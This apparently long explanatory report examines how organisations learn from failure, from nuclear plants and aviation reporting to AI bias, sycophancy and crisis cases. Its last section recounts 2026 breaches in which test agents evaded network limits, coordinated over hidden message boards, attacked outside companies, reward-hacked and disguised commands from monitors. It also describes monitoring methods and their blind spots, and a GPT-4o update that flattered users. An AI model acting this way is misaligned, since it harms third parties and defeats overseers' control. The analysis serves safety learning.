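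They followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. A simple count of shutdowns can mislead, because a plant that is closed for repairs cannot shut down again, and the risk is higher just after a restart. Their model therefore estimated the risk at each moment while a reactor was running:

risk at time t = baseline risk at t × plant and period factor × maintenance factor

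The baseline depends on how long the reactor has been running since its last shutdown. The maintenance factor accounts for the length of that shutdown and the time since the plant last refuelled. After these adjustments, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91 (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 54 per cent).

Much of the effort went into training. The industry increased its training staff eightfold between 1979 and 1989. It had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by only two-thirds. The NRC also expanded its programme for telling plants about problems elsewhere, which it had started before the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*. Simulators and information sharing already existed, so this part of the response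 fits the selection claim.

The study cannot show whether plants improved because they learned from the accident or because regulators forced them to change. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. Refuelling shutdowns grew from about 8 weeks to more than 14, which gave crews more time for maintenance. Plants might also have become more reliable without the accident, as their staff gained experience. Since every American plant was affected, a comparison with reactors in a country that changed its rules less would help.

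### How chance can look like learning

An organisation that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it learns nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose that 100 small airlines are equally safe and each can expect one accident a year. By chance, about eight of them will have three or more in a given year, averaging 3.3 each. The next year those eight will average one each, a 70 per cent fall that they may wrongly credit to new safety programmes.

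Regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern among nuclear plants. David and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from plants with a high risk before 1979. Only three plants had a higher estimated risk in 1986–91 than in 1976–79, and all three had been among the six with the lowest risk. But regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the average fall in risk of 49 per cent. The sample included every sizeable plant that had opened before 1976, whatever its record, so good and bad luck should have roughly cancelled out.

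*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a less obvious problem with studies that count an organisation's past successes and failures. A rocket company might have three successes, then a failure, then four successes and another failure. Between failures, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of successes rises. Each stretch ends in a failure, so failures always occur when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. A regression will therefore tend to show that successes make failure more likely. It will then show that past failures make failure less likely, which looks like learning.

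The paper tested this on random data in which every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of failure, whatever had happened before. There was nothing to learn, but the usual regression produced "significant" results about half the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent. The counts also keep growing, which makes the standard significance tests unreliable.

The paper then examined American liver transplants. The usual method seemed to show that hospitals learned when patients died within a day of surgery, but the same method found an effect about twice as large in random data. A better test measured whether a death in one operation changed the risk in the next. The risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher after a death, compared with an average of roughly 1 per cent, so there was no sign of learning. But this test could easily miss slow learning. A hospital might take a year to change its procedures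 after a death, and a temporary problem such as a staff shortage could cause two deaths in a row.

The criticism applies most directly to Madsen and Desai, who counted both successes and failures, so their launch result is the least secure for now. Haunschild and Sullivan also used past accidents, but their main finding is about the variety of causes, which the random-data test did not examine. The nuclear study did not use running counts. The paper does not claim to refute the earlier work, and it did not rerun those studies on their original data.

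These studies measured how often things went wrong, not what people did about it. An airline's accident rate could fall because it invented a better inspection method, copied one from a competitor or cancelled more flights in bad weather. So even if all the improvements are real, they are evidence that organisations can learn, but they don't show whether accidents produce new safety methods. To find out, researchers would need to trace the changes each organisation made and establish when the methods behind them were developed.

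### Why near misses can make people bolder

Near misses are much more common than disasters and do far less harm, so they could be an excellent source of lessons. Some statistical evidence supports this. In Haunschild and Sullivan's analysis of only those events less serious than accidents, airlines whose events had more varied causes later had fewer such events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes was associated with about 0.8 fewer events per 100,000 departures.

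People often take the wrong lesson from a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) by asking participants to judge a manager who had skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well; in another, the flaw caused a problem but the mission succeeded by luck; in a third, the mission failed. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the one whose mission had gone well, and more favourably than the one whose mission had failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

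In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through similar storms unharmed were more likely to drive. Everyone was given the same odds of damage, but those who knew about the near misses felt less at risk.

Lowering an estimate of risk after a near miss can be reasonable if nobody knew the odds beforehand. Suppose an engineer thinks a fault is equally likely to be serious, with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the spacecraft, or minor, with a 1 per cent chance. The overall risk is 25.5 per cent. If the spacecraft survives one flight with the fault, the probability that the fault is serious falls to about 34 per cent, and the risk on the next flight falls to about 17 per cent, which is still far too high for most missions. The participants in the rover experiment had less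 reason to lower their estimates, since they already had the odds.

In later experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and were more willing to take precautions if they saw it as one that had almost happened.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

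The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form describing what happened, what led to it and how people responded. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and can phone the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, and add the account to a database that anyone can search. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the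 person reported the event within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. They also publish a monthly bulletin and search the database for patterns. NASA cannot order changes, so the system depends on airlines, airports and regulators to act on its findings.

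It is hard to measure how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, if reports about a hazard double, the hazard may have become more common or more people may have decided to report it. The system is therefore much more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are.

### What a near miss requires

Somebody first has to notice a near miss, which is harder than noticing an accident because there may be no damage. If an AI agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails, its developer may never know unless the agent's commands were recorded. People also need an idea of what could have happened and why. The United crew's error looked minor to anyone who did not know how close the mountain was.

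Fear of punishment can keep people from reporting failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. As a result, she writes, many failures go unreported. Haunschild and Sullivan cite evidence that private pilots learn more from dangerous experiences than commercial pilots do, perhaps because commercial pilots answer to supervisors.

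Staff must also have the time to analyse reports and the means to pass on what they find. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators reduced the emergency cooling, much as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, recognised the danger and urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* observes that less severe reactor events have received much less attention than the major accidents, although some have taught the industry a great deal.

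After Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to pass such information between plants. By 1985, according to David and colleagues, it had more than 400 employees and a yearly budget of $44 million, though some of these resources went to inspecting plants and accrediting their training.

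## AI cases from biased algorithms to flattering chatbots

Aviation's confidential reports depend on pilots noticing a problem. An AI system in ordinary use can harm people for years before anyone notices, because each decision may look reasonable on its own and the fault appears only when somebody compares thousands of them. In the cases below, journalists, researchers, users and bereaved families revealed the harm, so each incident is usually dated from when the public learned of it.

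### Criminal risk scores

Many American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS, a widely used product from the company Northpointe, scores each defendant from 1 to 10. On 23 May 2016, four journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica argued in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained risk scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants had been arrested again within two years. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had such a score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did, 28 per cent of black defendants had been rated low risk, compared with 48 per cent of white defendants.

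Northpointe replied with a different comparison. Among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so the rating implied roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which rates a fair score should make equal across groups.

An invented example shows why a score usually cannot satisfy both sides. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, but 500 will reoffend in A and 300 in B. "Precision" is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the "miss rate" is the share of reoffenders the software fails to flag, and the "false alarm rate" is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

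| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 180 ÷ 300 = 60% |
| Miss rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% |
| False alarm rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 17% |

Precision and miss rates are equal, but among people who will not reoffend, those in A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in B. To raise B's false alarm rate to 40 per cent, the software would have to flag 280 people in B who will not reoffend. Precision in B would then fall to 180 ÷ 460, or 39 per cent, so a flagged person in B would be less likely to reoffend than a flagged person in A.

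Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule, in which p is the share of a group that reoffends (its "base rate"):

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates and the same precision, they cannot also have the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for black defendants, its false alarm rate for white defendants would be about 27 per cent. The actual false alarm rates were 23 per cent for white defendants and 45 per cent for black defendants, so the difference in base rates is enough to produce most of the gap.

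The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova also worked out what happens if a court gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high score. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference between the long and short penalties multiplied by the difference in false alarm rates. With penalties of one year and three years and the Broward County rates, black defendants who would not reoffend would on average serve 24 months × 0.21, or about five months, longer than their white counterparts. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of actual harm.

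The base rates may themselves be biased. ProPublica counted arrests, and if police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, the software learns from that bias too. None of these formulas can detect the bias, because they all use arrest records as the ground truth.

### Proofs from 2016 and from 1971

The first proof appeared four months after ProPublica's story. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions for scores that represent probabilities. A score of 60 per cent should mean a 60 per cent chance in each group, the average score among people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and the average score among people who do not reoffend should also be the same in each group. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.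 Even approximately meeting all three requires being close to one of those exceptions. The result applies to human judges as much as to software. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* followed in October.

Researchers on educational and employment tests had found a similar conflict 45 years earlier. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned many kinds of discrimination, and people began to ask whether entrance and hiring tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the work that followed. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a large testing company, called a test biased if its predictions for a group were consistently too high or too low. Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depended on how people used the scores, and proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed.

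The same year, Darlington put both definitions into a common form. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between group and success, and 0.5 between test score and success. Cleary's definition requires a correlation between group and test score of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, while Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, under which group should make no difference to the scores of equally successful people, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The three values are equal only if the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions in 2016.

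By 1976 the testing researchers had also defined the two measures in the COMPAS dispute, equal precision and equal error rates. The work almost stopped after they concluded that the choice between definitions depended on values, which statistics could not settle. In 1981 the federal employment service began to rank job applicants within their own ethnic group, and Congress banned the practice in 1991. The testing field kept one practical method, which compares how people of equal ability from different groups answer a single test question, but Hutchinson and Mitchell found no equivalent for the inputs of a machine learning model.

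Computer scientists had returned to the subject before ProPublica did. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), presented at a conference in 2012, proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, given an agreed way to measure similarity for the task. ProPublica credits its method, a simple table of errors, to Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army. In 2006 he studied another risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme and found that it wrongly rated 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of white men. He urged prisons to check their own scores in the same way.

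ProPublica's story therefore spread an old measurement and also led to new mathematics. Kleinberg and colleagues used the COMPAS dispute as their first example. Darlington's definitions match the modern ones only when the data follow a normal distribution, while the 2016 proofs need no such assumption. This gives the development claim some support, although the new knowledge was a limit on what any remedy could do. The proofs also came much faster than the boiler experiments, which took six years, but a proof doesn't require equipment such as radar or a test reactor.

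The case also exposes a weakness in the selection claim, which assumes that people can find the earlier research. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe some insights from test research as largely overlooked, so a field can repeat much of the work in a relevant literature it already has. A proof that no score can meet every definition of fairness leaves courts to choose one, and that choice remains political. The case has had a clearer influence on researchers. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of ways to test software for bias, uses it as an opening example.

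### Face analysis and the companies named in an audit

A company that sells face analysis has an easier problem, because it can make fewer mistakes for one group without making more for another. In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed whether a person in a photograph was male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified the members' skin types.

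The products were wrong for 6 to 12 per cent of faces overall, but the error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. The African photographs were often of lower quality, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were sharp, evenly lit and included many people of each skin type, and found the same pattern.

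Researchers already knew part of this. A 2011 study had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries worked better on faces from their own region. In 2012 Brendan Klare and colleagues found lower accuracy for women, black people and young adults. They also found that training a system on faces from one racial group generally improved its accuracy for that group. In 2015 the federal standards agency, NIST, reported that gender classifiers did worse on women. The audit added a more balanced set of photographs and separate results for darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4 per cent of the people in one of the standard test sets.

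The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
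| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit did better than Amazon and Kairos in 2018, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so a difference-in-differences calculation isn't possible. Amazon's error rate could have fallen from 50 per cent to 31 without any audit, about as large an improvement as Microsoft's. The comparison also has only five companies, and Kairos was not a clean control because its chief executive had publicly responded to the first audit.

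The timing is better evidence. All three named companies released new versions within 190 days of receiving the results, IBM within 66. Microsoft and IBM mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. Darker-skinned women saw the largest improvements, which would be expected if the companies were responding to the audit, though lighter-skinned men had almost no errors left to remove.

The companies mostly credited more varied training data, so they seem to have adopted a known remedy. But they could have improved on this narrow test without improving elsewhere. IBM got its reported error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, on its own copy of the test, by counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. In 2019 NIST studied 189 face recognition algorithms, which identify people rather than guess their sex. Many wrongly matched Asian and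 African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The remedy also had a drawback, since IBM built a more diverse collection from photographs that people had posted online without agreeing to such use.

In June 2020, during protests over racism and policing, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. The systems had become more accurate, but critics still objected that police could misuse a system that worked.

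Strictly speaking, the audit was research on products in use, not an incident, because it did not record anyone's injury. But it had the effect that an incident should have according to the selection claim. Publicity about a measured fault that names the companies can sometimes have this effect without a wrongful arrest happening first.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,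 so the update reached a very large number of people in only a few days.

OpenAI trains its models partly with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

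Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval has a weight of 20 per cent, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. Two changes then each add 10 percentage points to that weight. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by 6.8 to 6.2, so testing them separately would reveal no problem. With both, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4.

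OpenAI's tests before release missed the behaviour. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally, and its published rules for the model prohibited flattery, but it had no release test for it. Managers trusted these results over the expert testers' concerns, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

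Such tests had existed for more than two years. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, a competing AI developer, published questions in which imaginary users first described themselves and their opinions. The largest models gave the answer the user would prefer on more than 90 per cent of the questions about philosophy and about AI research. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from three companies, including OpenAI. In one of their tests, assistants reviewed an argument or poem more favourably if the user claimed to like it. They also found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their ratings, sometimes ranked a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. OpenAI described a very similar mechanism 18 months later.

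Methods for reducing sycophancy were less advanced than the test for it. In August 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced sycophancy by training models on artificial examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. They tested this mainly on multiple-choice opinions and simple false sums, which are very different from a conversation with a distressed person. Sharma's review test was close to the behaviour that users complained about and would have taken little effort to run, although a defender of OpenAI could reasonably say that the old tests might not have caught the new behaviour.

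The incident therefore mainly led to the adoption of sycophancy tests. OpenAI promised to add them to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality or honesty block its release. In August 2025 it reported that its next model, GPT-5, scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test that OpenAI had designed and run itself, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). That summer Anthropic tested its own models and several of OpenAI's, though not GPT-5, and found some sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3.

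New research followed in October 2025, when Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, flattering advice made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, but participants rated that advice more highly and trusted it more. A company that relies on user ratings may therefore not correct the problem unprompted. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

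### Users in crisis

The same update raised the question of how chatbots affect people who are already in danger. In August 2025, a California couple sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their son, Adam Raine, from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his suicide that April. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in court that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

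The hazard was already known. In 2016 Adam Miner and colleagues told four phone assistants, including Apple's Siri, "I want to commit suicide", and two referred the user to a helpline. OpenAI had also worked on the problem before the lawsuits. It wrote in its account of the April update that it already tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

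If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, the chatbot repeatedly used the familiar remedy of referring the user to help, and this was not enough. On the day the parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A model might mention a helpline when a user first spoke of suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. A test with only one question and one answer cannot detect this failure. Referral suited brief requests to a phone assistant, but people had begun to confide in chatbots for months at a time.

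OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. In October it published results for an updated GPT-5, developed with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the August version. OpenAI estimated that the model was more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations.

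The company also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying this by the 9 per cent failure rate would not give the number of harmful conversations, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the test. But with this many people at possible risk, even rare failures could affect many of them.

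OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, chose the conversations and reported the results. But it also recruited outside clinicians to judge more than 1,800 answers, and they found 39 to 52 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers than with GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts often differ over what a good answer is. More importantly, these figures describe only what the model wrote. To learn whether fewer people came to harm, researchers would need to follow users over time, with their consent and with data that only the companies hold.

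Outside scrutiny has grown more slowly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their companion chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI, the company in the earlier Florida case, and Google agreed to settle claims by several families. A settlement may compensate a family sooner, but it means no trial will examine the evidence in public. California's companion chatbot law took effect the same month. From July 2027 it will require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, though these counts will be as hard to interpret as the number of confidential reports in aviation.

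This case supports the development claim more than the sycophancy episode does. Helplines and clinical guidance had existed for a long time, and companies adopted more of both. Keeping a safeguard reliable over hundreds of messages was a newer problem, and developers worked on it after the lawsuits. However, they had other reasons to work on long conversations, and OpenAI has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to tell when its work began.

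### Dating the AI cases

| Hazard | First described | Test or remedy first shown | Incident or exposure | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors in risk scores | By 2006 | Measures by 1976, no agreed remedy | 2016 | None agreed |
| Unequal errors in face analysis | 2011 to 2012 | 2012, more suitable training data | 2018 | Partial, at the named companies from 2018 |
| Sycophancy | 2022 | Test in 2022, partial remedy in 2023 | April 2025 | Tests at OpenAI from 2025 |
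| Poor responses to users in crisis | By 2016 | Referral by 2016, long conversations from 2025 on company tests | 2024 to 2025 | Referral common, the rest uncertain |

The dates for risk scores and sycophancy make earlier research look more complete than it was. Researchers had shown how to measure these harms well before anyone could reliably prevent them. A company could still have used the measurements to decide to delay a release or withdraw a product. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after users found the fault, and it didn't need a new training method to do so.

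## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and the response to them

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. Both companies have published detailed accounts of the breaches and of what they changed afterwards, so readers can check which of the safeguards were new.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

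The agents had been taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text, or "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another and getting around the limits on internet access.

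An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but according to OpenAI's technical report they saw no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had internet access and a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and then attacked OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when staff stopped the tests in response to another alert.

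Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier events as warnings the company missed or did not act on. The managers who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May. Similarly, an engineer understood the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, but his warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

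OpenAI also let in two outside investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

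Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Each of them was therefore much more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their attempts to look up solutions, but the attack was reward hacking under either explanation.

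### The breaches in Anthropic's records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three breaches among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Anthropic had asked its model, Claude, to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and had told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

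Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

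These breaches involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of run records, after the tests were over. A company that reads a random 1 per cent of its records has about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of six bad runs.

Anthropic's July search also missed a set of records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach. It dated from January, which made it the earliest known breach, about six months before the one that prompted people to look. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found its breaches for a long time if OpenAI had kept quiet. American railways similarly learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own.

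The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported related behaviour in August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, had taken two unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. The institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and it thinks this may have contributed to their actions.

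### What the companies stopped

Both companies began with restrictions. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI has since stressed that the pause did not halt all research.

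Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it began its search. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some of this training was still on hold at the end of August. Axios reported the pauses in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Earlier in August, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

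OpenAI paused partly because of the Hugging Face breach and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be good enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in its safety rules. It might have paused some training for the second reason alone, though probably not in July.

The pauses gave both companies time to install safeguards, and both had reason to work quickly because they needed to resume training. But each company set its own conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them.

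### Older safeguards, applied more widely

OpenAI's technical report states that many of the methods behind its higher alignment standards were in development well before the breach. The company has an interest in appearing prepared, but most of these methods have a public history.

The first remedy is isolation. OpenAI now requires risky code to run in separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls around them. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security programme it had started in April. In 1973 Butler Lampson had already described the "confinement problem" of how to stop a program from leaking information. He warned that a program could use channels that nobody had intended for communication, much as OpenAI's agents later did. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended denying access by default.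 Engineers still have no general way to find every unintended channel, so isolation can prevent some escapes but not all.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is much newer. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and about 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers also found that if they penalised the model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Anthropic designed its new monitor for training with this in mind, to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

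By July 2026 OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which it considered its riskiest work. It had not applied these monitors to the cyber evaluations. It now requires them whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol with access to tools. Fast detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the reasoning and actions together. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

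OpenAI estimates that monitoring AI agents takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as running them. If the monitored agents account for only half of a company's computation, monitoring adds about 10 per cent to the total. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors using what it had learned from the breach, which makes the result weaker evidence. An earlier alert might also have changed nothing, since staff had let the test continue after an alert on 27 June.

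Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its breaches, but a monitor that read the records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Monitors therefore need records that the agent cannot alter.

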